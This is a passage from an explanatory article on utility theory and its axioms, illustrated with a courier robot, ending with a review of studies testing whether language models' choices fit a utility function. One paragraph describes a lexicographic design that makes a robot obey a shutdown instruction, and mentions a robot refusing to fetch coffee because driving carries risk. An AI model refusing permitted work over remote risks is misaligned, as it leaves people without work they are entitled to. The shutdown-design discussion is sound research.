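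The argument also claims that advanced AI will avoid exploitation. In response, Bales observes that company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cycles, despite strong commercial pressure to decide well. He calls such considerations "handwavey" and relies more on comparing costs and benefits. An exploitable preference does no harm unless someone knows about it, wants to take advantage of it, and has the right things to trade. Someone that determined could also take advantage of a consistent agent by lying to it or threatening it.

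However, making preferences fully consistent takes effort that could improve the system in other ways, and it may require an impossible amount of computation. Bales also considers an AI with cyclic preferences that is building its successor. To remove the cycle, the AI would have to leave one of its own preferences out of the successor. The successor might then pay for something that the original AI considers worse.

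He concludes that the costs plausibly outweigh the benefits. This is a judgement, and the balance might differ for an AI that constantly trades with others that can read its code, a case he mentions but doesn't explore. An agent can also suffer losses without a trader, if ordinary events present it with the wrong sequence of choices. He still thinks a weaker claim holds, that the pressure to be competent will push AI towards consistent preferences, especially in situations it meets often or where others are likely to exploit it.

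The last claim is that it would be useful to know that an AI acts as if it maximises expected utility. Bales replies that *any* behaviour fits this description. For example, an agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot, and the carrot for an apple seems to have cyclic preferences, but it might value a banana most at first, then a carrot, then an apple. The description rules out some behaviour only if we limit the utility functions an AI could have, for example to fairly simple ones. Setting that limit requires knowledge of future systems, which the argument was not supposed to need.

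## Choosing by expected utility when outcomes are uncertain

As the first section explained, a ranking of outcomes isn't enough to decide whether the door-A policy is better than the door-B policy. This hasn't mattered so far, because the courier could always check door A first. Now suppose its sensor breaks, so it must choose between door B, which guarantees delivery without return, and trying door A unchecked.

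| Utility of delivery and return, delivery only, no delivery | Door A | Door B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10, 6, 0 | $0.8\cdot10+0.2\cdot0=8$ | 6 |
| 10, 9, 0 | $0.8\cdot10+0.2\cdot0=8$ | 9 |

Both rows rank the three outcomes in the same order, but door A has the higher expected utility in the first and door B in the second. With the best outcome fixed at 10 and the worst at 0, door B is better exactly when delivery only is worth more than 8. The ranking implies only that it is worth between 0 and 10. More generally, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that if an agent prefers $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, we still can't tell whether it prefers $y$ to an even chance of $x$ or $z$. To settle such choices, the agent needs preferences between gambles as well as between outcomes.

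### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Trying door A, for example, is a lottery with a 0.8 chance of delivery and return and a 0.2 chance of no delivery. Write $pL+(1-p)N$ for the lottery that leads to lottery $L$ with probability $p$ and to lottery $N$ otherwise. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries:

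- Completeness: for all $L$ and $M$, $L\succsim M$ or $M\succsim L$.
- Transitivity: if $L\succsim M$ and $M\succsim N$, then $L\succsim N$.
- Independence: for all $L$, $M$, $N$ and every $p$ with $0<p\le1$, $L\succsim M$ if and only if $pL+(1-p)N\succsim pM+(1-p)N$.
- Continuity: if $L\succsim M\succsim N$, then for some $p$ between 0 and 1, $pL+(1-p)N\sim M$.

Their theorem is that preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that

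$$L\succsim M\iff\sum_x L(x)\,u(x)\;\ge\;\sum_x M(x)\,u(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the probability that $L$ gives to outcome $x$. The utilities are fixed except for their zero and unit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Under the first two conditions, the agent has a weak order on lotteries. Under independence, any part that two lotteries share makes no difference to which is better. Suppose the ward is open only one day in four, and the courier finds out only when it arrives. Door A then gives a 0.2 chance of delivery and return, and door B gives a 0.25 chance of delivery only. On the other three days the courier fails whichever door it chose, so independence requires it to choose the same door as when the ward is always open.

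A weak order doesn't guarantee this. For example, a courier might penalise risk by scoring each policy as its average utility minus a tenth of the variance. If the ward is always open, door A scores $8-1.6=6.4$ and door B scores 6, so the courier chooses door A. If the ward is open one day in four, door A scores $2-1.6=0.4$ and door B scores $1.5-0.675=0.825$, so it switches to door B. Its preferences are complete and transitive because they come from a numerical score, but they violate independence.

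Continuity adds that every outcome between the best and the worst has a break-even point, which determines its utility. Suppose delivery with return has utility 10 and no delivery has utility 0. If the courier considers a 0.6 chance of delivery with return, and otherwise no delivery, exactly as good as certain delivery without return, then delivery without return has utility 6. If the break-even point were 0.9, its utility would be 9.

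Independence then lets us replace any outcome in a lottery with its break-even gamble. With a working sensor, the check-first policy gives delivery and return with probability 0.8 and delivery alone with probability 0.2. If we replace the delivery-only outcome with a 0.6 chance of delivery and return, the total chance of delivery and return is $0.8+0.2\cdot0.6=0.92$, and the expected utility is 9.2. We can reduce every policy to a single chance of the best outcome in this way, and the policy with the highest chance is best.

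The theorem takes the probabilities as given, but in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived them from the agent's preferences. He showed that an agent whose preferences satisfy seven conditions acts as if it had both a utility function and its own probabilities. *On rereading Savage* (Pawitan and Lee, 2021) explains each condition. A courier with no records of how often door A is locked could still have a probability that it is locked, which its choices between bets would reveal. Savage's counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle, which says that if two options have the same consequences when an event does not occur, the agent should compare them only by their consequences when it does.

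### Allais's objection to independence

Maurice Allais, a French economist, raised the best-known objection to independence at a meeting in 1952. Pawitan and Lee present it as a lottery with 100 tickets, one of which the chooser draws at random. The prizes are in thousands of dollars:

| Bet | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| II | 0 | 2,500 | 500 |
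| III | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| IV | 0 | 2,500 | 0 |

Most people prefer I to II, because I makes them rich for certain. Most also prefer IV to III, because IV offers a much larger prize at almost the same odds. No utility function is consistent with both preferences. If we set $u(0)=0$, preferring I to II means that $u(500)>0.1\,u(2500)+0.89\,u(500)$, which simplifies to $0.11\,u(500)>0.1\,u(2500)$. III then has a higher expected utility than IV.

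The pattern is common. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* (2025) recounts a version that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, in which 82% of respondents made the first of these choices and 83% the second. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) describes another version, which uses the courier's probabilities. People choose a certain 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 over a 25% chance of 3,000. A courier with these preferences would go through door B when the ward was always open, and through door A when it was open one day in four.

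The standard reply is that people who choose this way have made a mistake, as the table shows. Tickets 12–100 pay the same in I as in II, and the same in III as in IV, so they can't be a reason to prefer one bet in either pair. For tickets 1–11, the choice between I and II is identical to the choice between III and IV. Savage first chose I and IV, but after seeing this he switched from IV to III and wrote that he had "corrected an error". *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023) reports that most experimental subjects also conform to expected utility when the bets are rewritten to make the shared payoffs obvious.

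This is good evidence that many people accept the axiom once they see how it applies, but it doesn't show that they are right to. One could reply that drawing ticket 1 in bet II means getting nothing after turning down a certain fortune, while in bet IV they would probably have won nothing anyway. Pawitan and Lee also point out that the sure-thing principle doesn't determine which of the two choices to change, so Savage could equally have kept IV and switched from I to II.

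They also argue for the principle by supposing that both choices depend on the same draw. Bets I and IV together pay 500, 3,000 and 500 on the three groups of tickets, and so do II and III together. Preferring I and IV would then mean preferring one package to an identical one. But this assumes that someone who prefers each bet separately must also prefer the two together. A person who values certainty could reasonably deny that, because also holding bet IV changes the value of bet I to them.

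Defenders of Allais's choices can also keep independence by redescribing the outcomes. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* lets an outcome include what the chooser would have received from the other option. Winning nothing after turning down a certain 3,000 is then a different outcome from winning nothing when both options were risky, and the usual choices no longer violate independence. As with cyclic preferences, this reply needs some limit on which outcomes count as different.

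The alternative is to give up independence. In Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, an agent weights each outcome by a function $\pi(p)$ of its probability. Pawitan and Lee show that Allais's choices require $\pi(0.89)+\pi(0.11)<1$, so two chances that add up to certainty together get less weight than certainty itself. *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon* calculates that shifting the mixing probabilities in the independence axiom by only 0.02 is enough to reconcile it with one set of Allais choices, although this covers only the four lotteries involved.

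### When continuity fails

Continuity fails when an agent considers some outcome so bad that no prize could justify any risk of it. Suppose the alarm at door A wakes patients in intensive care, and the hospital wants the courier to treat this as infinitely worse than failing to deliver. The courier ranks delivery and return first, delivery only second, and the alarm last. Continuity requires some gamble between the first and last outcomes to be exactly as good as delivery only. But any gamble with some chance of the alarm is worse than delivery only, and the gamble with no chance of it is better, so no gamble is equally good.

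A large penalty doesn't have the same effect, because however large it is, the courier will still accept a small enough risk. If the alarm has utility $-M$ and occurs with probability $\varepsilon$, the courier will risk it for delivery and return, rather than choose delivery only, whenever $M<4/\varepsilon-10$. With a risk of 0.2, a penalty of 10 makes it indifferent between the two. With a risk of one in a thousand, it will take the chance as long as the penalty is below 3,990.

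In 1954, Melvin Hausner proved that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms still maximises expected utility, but its utilities are lists of numbers, which it compares lexicographically, using later numbers only to break ties. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, identify a case in which two numbers are enough. They assume that there is one infinitely bad outcome and that continuity holds among all the others. The agent then compares options first by the probability of avoiding the bad outcome, and breaks ties by the expected utility given that it avoids it. With its sensor repaired, the courier's options are:

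| Policy | Probability of avoiding the alarm | Expected utility without the alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Door A | 0.8 | 10 |
| Door B | 1 | 6 |
| Check first | 1 | 9.2 |

Checking first is best, and door B is better than door A however much the hospital values the robot's return.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, use the same structure for a robot that must obey an instruction to shut down. ("Non-Archimedean" means that some values are infinitely larger than others.) The robot's utility is a list of two numbers, with obedience first and its tasks second, so obedience takes priority but the tasks still count. If the designer used a fixed bonus for obeying instead, it would have to exceed anything the robot could gain by disobeying, so it would need to grow with the number of tasks the robot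 might otherwise complete. An infinite bonus would give every option that obeys infinite utility, and the robot couldn't tell a useful one from a useless one.

The drawback is that the second number matters only when two policies tie exactly on the first. If every trip carried a one-in-a-million risk of setting off the alarm, the courier would stay in the hall forever. If it estimated the risks from experience, two policies would hardly ever tie, and it would ignore delivery almost completely. Benavoli and colleagues describe a robot that may refuse to drive to fetch coffee because driving always has some chance of killing someone. They consider the shutdown instruction an easier case because it is clear and its consequences are simpler to model. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that goals that really allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

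Designers often use a limit on risk instead. Suppose the sensor is broken again and the courier must maximise expected utility, counting an alarm as 0, while keeping the chance of an alarm at or below 10%. Door A breaks the limit, so door B is better. But if the courier tosses a fair coin to choose between the doors, the chance of an alarm is exactly 10% and the expected utility is 7, which is higher than the 6 from door B. This violates independence, because door B is better than door A, but an even mixture of the two is better than an even mixture of door B with itself. The best policy here has to be random, whereas Shakerinava and colleagues prove that lexicographic agents don't need to randomise if the problem is finite and the agent discounts later rewards.

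### Spreading utility over a sequence of choices

The courier's utilities apply to whole runs, but a program that learns by trial and error usually receives a reward after each step. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of this approach, proposed that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of such rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* shows exactly which preferences can be expressed this way.

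The options are lotteries over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions. If the agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms, each history has a utility, and one can define the reward for each step as the change in utility it brings. The rewards then add up correctly, but the reward for a step may depend on everything that happened before it. To make it depend only on the latest observation and action, the preferences must satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. Let $t$ be one step, $A$ and $B$ lotteries over what follows, and $t\cdot A$ the result of putting $t$ before $A$. The axiom requires that for some $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which may depend on $t$ but not on $A$ or $B$,

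$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B\;\sim\;\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

In terms of utilities, this means that

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big(u(A)-u(B)\big).$$

An earlier step can shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse it. Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are rewards $r(t)$ such that $u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h)$ for every history $h$, where the empty history has utility 0. On the runs that are possible for the courier, its utilities fit this form with $\gamma=1$, a reward of 6 for handing over the parcel, and a reward of 4 for arriving back in the hall without it.

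Suppose the courier makes one delivery in the morning and another in the afternoon, recharging in between, and the hospital wants it to use a different door each time so that neither floor wears out. In the afternoon, the reward for using door B must be higher than the reward for using door A if the morning trip was through door A, and lower if it was through door B. No fixed pair of rewards can meet both conditions, so this goal doesn't fit. The example in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* has the same structure, with an agent that must take different actions in two states.

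The designer can fix this by adding the morning's door to what the robot observes in the afternoon, so that the reward can depend on it. The axioms in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) similarly let preferences depend on a quantity that the model updates at each step.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a condition they call memorylessness, which is weaker than the fifth axiom. Under it, the past never changes how the agent ranks possible futures. This condition also produces a reward and a multiplier for each step, but the multiplier can be greater than 1, so an early step can make later differences matter more. The goal of using different doors violates even this condition.

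Abel and Ho describe an earlier result that starts from policies instead of histories. For any finite problem of this kind, there is a way to divide the policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones that no reward for single steps can express. But some of these divisions are strange. Two courier policies might differ only in what the robot would do if it found door B locked, which never happens. They produce the same histories, so an agent that cares only about histories can't prefer one to the other.

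Runs that never end cause another difficulty. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats one policy as at least as good as another if its total reward is at least as high from some point on. Suppose one policy earns 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, while another earns 0.5 at the first step and nothing afterwards. The first total alternates between 1 and 0 and the second stays at 0.5, so neither policy is at least as good as the other. The agent therefore can't compare them, even though it can compare any two lotteries over finite histories.

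### Having a utility function without maximising it

An agent that can compare all its policies may still have no best one, just as the courier had no earliest time to leave after noon. Suppose the courier uses the free check from earlier, which is right nine times in ten. The courier checks door A a fixed number of times, then picks the door with the higher expected utility given the reports.

| Checks | Expected utility |
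| --- | --- |
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 8.76 |
| 2 | 8.94 |
| 3 | 9.08 |

The expected utility can get arbitrarily close to 9.2 but never reaches it, because any finite number of reports might be misleading. For any number of checks the courier chooses, some larger number would be better. If it never stops checking, it never delivers the parcel and gets 0. Its preferences satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the first half of preference by utility holds. The second half requires the courier to choose an option of highest utility, which it cannot do because no such option exists.

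A best option may also exist but be impractical or impossible to find. Suppose the courier has to visit 15 wards in the quickest order. There are about 1.3 trillion orders, and a program that tried a million per second would need 15 days. Cleverer methods are much faster, but in the worst case every known exact method still takes time that grows exponentially with the number of wards. For some problems, no method works. If reaching a goal has utility 1 and everything else has utility 0, expected utility is just the probability of success. A program that could always find the highest expected utility could then solve the threshold problem that Madani and colleagues proved undecidable.

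An agent could lower each option's utility to reflect the time and effort spent searching for it, so that a quick, adequate choice might have the highest utility. But the agent would then have to work out how long to search, which also takes time and effort.

The economist Herbert Simon proposed satisficing as an alternative. The agent sets a level that counts as good enough and takes the first option it finds that reaches that level. With a level of 9, the courier that can check without penalty makes three checks and then goes. With 15 wards, it could accept the first route that takes less than an hour. Satisficing requires only that some option be good enough.

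The level is hard to set. If the courier set it at 9.2, it would never find a policy that qualified. If it set the level at 6, going straight through door B would qualify, even though a single free check would raise the courier's expected utility to 8.76. An agent can adjust the level as it searches, lowering it when nothing qualifies and raising it when options qualify too easily. Its choice will still depend on the order in which it considers the options, so two couriers with the same utilities and available policies may choose differently.

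It also matters whether the level applies to policies or to outcomes. A courier that accepts any policy with an expected utility of at least 6 may try door A without checking it first, since that policy has an expected utility of 8. If the hospital wants every outcome to be worth at least 6, door A doesn't qualify, because one day in five it leads to an outcome worth 0. A level for outcomes defines a goal, because it divides them into successes and failures, and the courier can guarantee that goal by going through door B.

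## Testing whether an agent's choices fit a utility function

Bales's fruit-swapping agent illustrates the general objection that preference by utility is an empty axiom, because all behaviour maximises some utility function. To construct such a function, let $h^*$ be the agent's complete history, meaning everything it did and observed, and set $u(h^*)=1$ and $u(h)=0$ for every other history $h$. No history has utility above 1, so the agent did as well as possible.

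The proof also works when outcomes depend on chance. A policy can then lead to many histories, so we give utility 1 to every history in which the agent always follows its policy, and 0 to the rest. The policy has expected utility 1, the highest possible. A courier that drove in circles until its battery ran out would maximise such a function. Philosophers often argue that utility representations are easy to obtain, as Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar note in *Incoherent Values?* (2026).

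### Making the axiom testable

The proof works only if utility may depend on the whole history. Suppose the courier's utility depends only on its job and remaining battery, and that more battery is better. In the money pump, it chose three trades that took it from the ward job with 5 units of battery back to the ward job with 2. The ward job with 2 units would therefore need at least as much utility as the ward job with 5, which contradicts the assumption that more battery is better. If utility could also depend on the number of trades, the contradiction would disappear, because trading itself could add utility.

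A test also needs the assumption that more battery is better. Without it, the courier could be indifferent between everything, and any choice would maximise its utility. If the outcomes are uncertain, a test also needs some information about beliefs. When the courier's sensor is broken, going straight through door B could mean that the courier values delivery without return at more than 8, or that it has the original utilities but thinks door A is unlocked with probability below 0.6.

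Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, restrict utility in a different way. They ask how much more likely a policy is to arise from optimising a randomly drawn reward function than from picking a policy at random. This comparison measures how well optimisation explains the policy, which is more informative than asking whether some reward function fits. They also consider sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states or moves, so an agent has to plan ahead. In toy environments with 10 states and 4 actions, the most useful clue for telling optimised policies from random ones was how often a policy stayed in the same state, which happened less often in policies that scored as more goal-directed.

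### Counting cycles

The most direct test is to offer the agent every pair of options and look for cycles of three, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. Three options make three pairs, so there are eight possible sets of choices, two of which are cycles. An agent that tossed a coin for each pair would therefore produce cycles in a quarter of triples on average. If the agent makes a strict choice in every pair and no triple is a cycle, its choices form a ranking, and a utility function can represent any finite ranking.

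The number of cycles in an agent's choices is a poor measure of how far the agent is from having a ranking. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, imagine someone who prefers the larger of any two numbers from 0 to 101, except in one pair. If the person prefers 0 to 2, there is one cycle, made up of 0, 1 and 2. If the person instead prefers 0 to 101, there are 100 cycles, one for each number in between. In either case, reversing a single choice would remove all the cycles.

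### Choices under a budget

Economists often know only what someone bought at different prices. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, tests whether such purchases fit a utility function. Let $x^i$ be the bundle of goods the agent chose at prices $p^i$. It is revealed preferred to $x^j$ if the agent could have afforded $x^j$ at the time, so that $p^i\cdot x^i\ge p^i\cdot x^j$, or if a chain of such comparisons leads from $x^i$ to $x^j$. GARP requires that

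$$x^i \text{ is revealed preferred to } x^j\;\Rightarrow\;p^j\cdot x^j\le p^j\cdot x^i.$$

In words, if the agent has shown that it likes $x^i$ at least as much as $x^j$, it must not later choose $x^j$ when $x^i$ is cheaper.

Suppose the courier spends its 5 units on short errands to the ward and the laboratory, and the battery cost of each errand changes from day to day:

| Day | Cost of a ward errand | Cost of a laboratory errand | Errands chosen | Their cost | Cost of the other day's errands |
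| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 1 ward, 2 laboratory | 5 | 4 |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 2 ward, 1 laboratory | 5 | 4 |

On Monday, the courier could have done Tuesday's errands and one more ward errand. If more errands are better, it must prefer Monday's errands to Tuesday's. By the same reasoning, its choice on Tuesday implies that it prefers Tuesday's errands to Monday's, so these two days violate GARP.

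In 1967, the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP exactly when some utility function that increases with the amount of each good explains them all. His theorem covers goods that an agent can buy in any amount. An equivalent condition is that there are numbers $U_i$ and positive numbers $\lambda_i$ such that

$$U_j\le U_i+\lambda_i\,p^i\cdot(x^j-x^i)\quad\text{for all } i,j.$$

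Here $U_i$ is the utility of the $i$th bundle and $\lambda_i$ is roughly the value of one more unit of budget. For the courier, the condition gives $U_{\text{Tue}}\le U_{\text{Mon}}-\lambda_{\text{Mon}}$ and $U_{\text{Mon}}\le U_{\text{Tue}}-\lambda_{\text{Tue}}$. Adding these gives $\lambda_{\text{Mon}}+\lambda_{\text{Tue}}\le0$, which is impossible because both $\lambda$ values must be positive.

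Afriat also suggested measuring how serious a violation is by shrinking the budgets until the violation disappears. The courier's violation disappears when both budgets shrink to 4 units, so the courier's efficiency is 80%. A perfect score means little if the agent could not have failed. For example, if the costs had been the same on both days and only the battery had differed, any choices that used all the battery would have satisfied GARP.

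### Why noisy choices can look intransitive

People and language models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose an agent has a fixed ranking but picks the worse option in a pair 10% of the time. If it compares each of the three pairs in a triple once, the chance of a cycle is $0.9\cdot0.9\cdot0.1+0.1\cdot0.1\cdot0.9=0.09$. An agent with a transitive ranking can therefore still produce occasional cycles.

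Repeating the questions reduces this problem. Let $P_{xy}$ be the probability that the agent chooses $x$ over $y$. If the agent has one ranking and errs less than half the time, its choices satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which means that $P_{xz}\ge\tfrac12$ whenever $P_{xy}\ge\tfrac12$ and $P_{yz}\ge\tfrac12$.

An agent that always chooses by a ranking can still violate this condition if its ranking changes. Regenwetter and colleagues describe an adviser who lets a student pick two of three meeting places, A, B and C, and then chooses the nearer one. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, and from nearest to farthest the places rank ABC, BCA and CAB on those days. She therefore chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, although her choices are transitive on each day.

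Such mixtures of rankings have their own test. Whenever an agent ranks $x$ above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, it must also rank $x$ above $z$, so

$$P_{xy}+P_{yz}-P_{xz}\le1.$$

The adviser passes, since $\tfrac23+\tfrac23-\tfrac13=1$. A second adviser, who chooses A over B and B over C 90% of the time but A over C only 70% of the time, fails with a total of 1.1. But he satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, so neither test implies the other. For up to five options, a set of choice probabilities fits some mixture of rankings exactly when every triple satisfies the inequality, as *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* (2022) explains.

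Another approach is to fit a random-utility model, which adds noise to the utilities themselves. In Thurstone's version, each option's utility varies around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, independently of the others, and the agent picks whichever option has the higher utility at that moment. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution,

$$P_{xy}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right).$$

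If the means differ by 1 and each variance is ½, the agent picks the better option about 84% of the time. To check the model, a researcher fits it to some pairs and uses it to predict the agent's choices in the others. If the predictions are good, a single scale summarises the choices well, but the choices may still contain cycles. In the earlier example, ranking the numbers from 0 to 101 would predict all but one of the 5,151 choices, even though those choices contain 100 cycles.

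### Tversky's gambles

The best-known experiment on human intransitivity is in Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). His five gambles ranged from a 7/24 chance of winning \$5.00 to an 11/24 chance of winning \$4.00, with the chance rising by 1/24 and the prize falling by 25 cents at each step. He expected people to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize, but to choose the better chance when comparing the first gamble with the last. The courier's battery gauge led to a cycle in the same way.

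Tversky held a preliminary session with 18 students and kept the 8 who showed some tendency to choose intransitively. Each faced all 10 pairs of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between. Most of them produced cycles of the kind he had predicted. Because he selected subjects who already showed this tendency, the experiment could show that some people choose intransitively but not how common they are.

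Tversky counted someone as preferring a gamble if they chose it most of the time, so he was testing weak stochastic transitivity, which the adviser also violates. Regenwetter and colleagues instead tested for mixtures of rankings, using his data and data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found violations no more often than the 5% or so they would expect by chance. This shows that transitive preferences could have produced the data, but not that they did. Someone whose preferences cycled in one direction half the time and in the other direction the rest would choose each option in every pair equally often, and so would pass their test.

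In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) objects to their model of variation, which assumes that a person draws a new ranking for every choice. He instead assumes that a person keeps the same preferences throughout a block of questions but makes random errors. With his method, researchers can look for cycles within a block, which overall choice rates may hide.

Replications of the experiment have also reached different conclusions. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that recent studies did not reproduce Tversky's pattern. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and find that many individuals violated weak stochastic transitivity in predictable ways. Their model, in which people compare gambles one feature at a time, fits most of these individuals very well. But such violations can also occur when a person's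 ranking of the gambles changes, so intransitive preferences remain unproven.

### Language models' choices between outcomes

Language models suit these tests because they can answer thousands of questions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, used 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%. They gave pairs of outcomes to 23 models and told them to answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they averaged the answers over both orders of the options. They then fitted Thurstone's model and tested it on held-out pairs.

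The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, a random triple had a less than 1% chance of forming a cycle, compared with 25% if coin tosses decided each choice. This is strong evidence that the averaged answers roughly follow a ranking, although 500 outcomes contain more than 20 million triples, so even a 1% rate would leave about 200,000 cycles. All the models were from 2024 or earlier.

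Mazeika and colleagues also varied the wording, language, option labels and surrounding text for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, and found that the utilities stayed highly correlated. The order of the options did affect some answers. When GPT-4o chose between \$3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first, but it consistently chose the money when the amount was \$10,000 and the car when it was \$1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always pick A" as a way to express indifference when the prompt forces a choice. In support, they found that averaging over both orders improved predictions on held-out pairs. The example fits this interpretation, but averaging would also make a pure habit of picking the first option look like indifference.

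In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) tested what averaging can hide. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 which of two moral violations was worse. The violations covered seven principles, such as loyalty and fairness, at six levels of severity. Presenting the options in both orders gave 12 sets of 21 choices for each model, or 60 sets in total. The researchers recorded the probabilities each model assigned to the two possible replies instead of sampling answers.

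| Test | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
| --- | --- |
| One ranking, followed at least half the time in every pair | 36 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 |
| A mixture of rankings | 13 |

If each of the 21 majorities were a coin toss, only about one set in 416 would form a ranking, so 36 out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. But reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. Some changes were large. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst of the seven violations to the second least bad.

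After the researchers averaged each model's answers over severity and order, four of the five models passed both the first and third tests. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. Wasson and colleagues conclude that averaging created a structure that wasn't there. Averaging may instead have removed a bias towards one position and revealed a weak preference. The researchers also had to turn off reasoning, so their results may not apply to models that think before answering.

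Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for several rankings within one model. They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 jokes, 50 people in moral dilemmas, 50 cities by population and 50 isotopes by half-life, using four wordings and both orders for every pair. They tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if $P_{xy}$ and $P_{yz}$ are at least ½, $P_{xz}$ is at least as large as both. The models violated this condition significantly, even when the researchers analysed each wording and order separately.

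Their conclusion that no single noisy ranking can explain the data needs a qualification, because it assumes that every option has the same kind of noise. Mazeika and colleagues let the variance differ between outcomes, and such a model can violate strong stochastic transitivity, although it always satisfies the weak version. One example from the data is harder to explain with a single scale. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

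A mixture of rankings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ranking. For the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of about 4.9 rankings, while Gemma 4 31B needed only one. Several models also needed more than one ranking for city populations, which have a correct order, so a mixture can come from uncertain knowledge as well as from conflicting values.

Ajayi and colleagues tested whether models' preferences extend sensibly to new cases. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote seven versions of each, ordered from least to most desirable. After checking these sets, they kept 100 and had models choose between each version and each of 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model passes for a given set and comparison outcome if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one.

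Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was 59.5%. The models picked the better of two versions from the same ladder 97.3% of the time, so the failures were not due to an inability to tell which version was better. Predictions on held-out choices were also good. The test is strict in that one small dip among the seven versions counts as a failure, but it also passes a model that rejects all seven versions every time. This leniency may have helped Claude Opus 4.6, which had the highest pass rate, 80.1% with reasoning, but whose choices often changed little from one version to the next.

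Larger models weren't consistently better, contrary to the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found. Among the GPT-5.4 models, the middle size did best both with and without reasoning:

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped all three, but GLM-4.5's pass rate fell from 79.5% to 70.7% when it reasoned.

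### From answers to actions

Forced choices are a limited test of preference by utility. They can't show whether a model's preferences are complete, because a model that can't compare two outcomes must still pick one. *Mind the Gap* (2026) therefore adds the options "Equal Preference" and "Depends / Cannot Decide", which separate indifference from the lack of a view. Answering "A" to a hypothetical question also doesn't bring about outcome A, so a model's answers could fit a utility function perfectly even if its actions didn't.

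Mazeika and colleagues partly tested this by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. That suggests a connection between the models' open-ended answers and their fitted utilities, but the axiom requires an agent to choose a best option every time. Some of the misses may come from errors in the fitted utilities, especially when two options are nearly tied. The models also only stated their choices and did not have to act on them.

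*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fits utilities in much the same way, using 136 to 168 outcomes per domain, and reports a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. Such a gap shows that the fitted utilities don't predict actions on their own, but not why. If a courier ranked delivery with return above delivery alone in a questionnaire and then went through door B, its answers might not reflect the utilities it acts on. Alternatively, it might have the utilities it reported but believe that door A is locked.

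## Deciding whether an action can be carried out given what the agent believes

An agent's actions depend on its beliefs as well as its utilities. For example, a courier that believes door A is locked will not go through it, however much it values coming back. Action closure is an axiom about how an agent's beliefs and actions fit together. For each belief state and each action the agent may choose there, a designer can check the axiom by testing first whether the agent can carry out the action, and then whether the model covers what the agent will believe afterwards.

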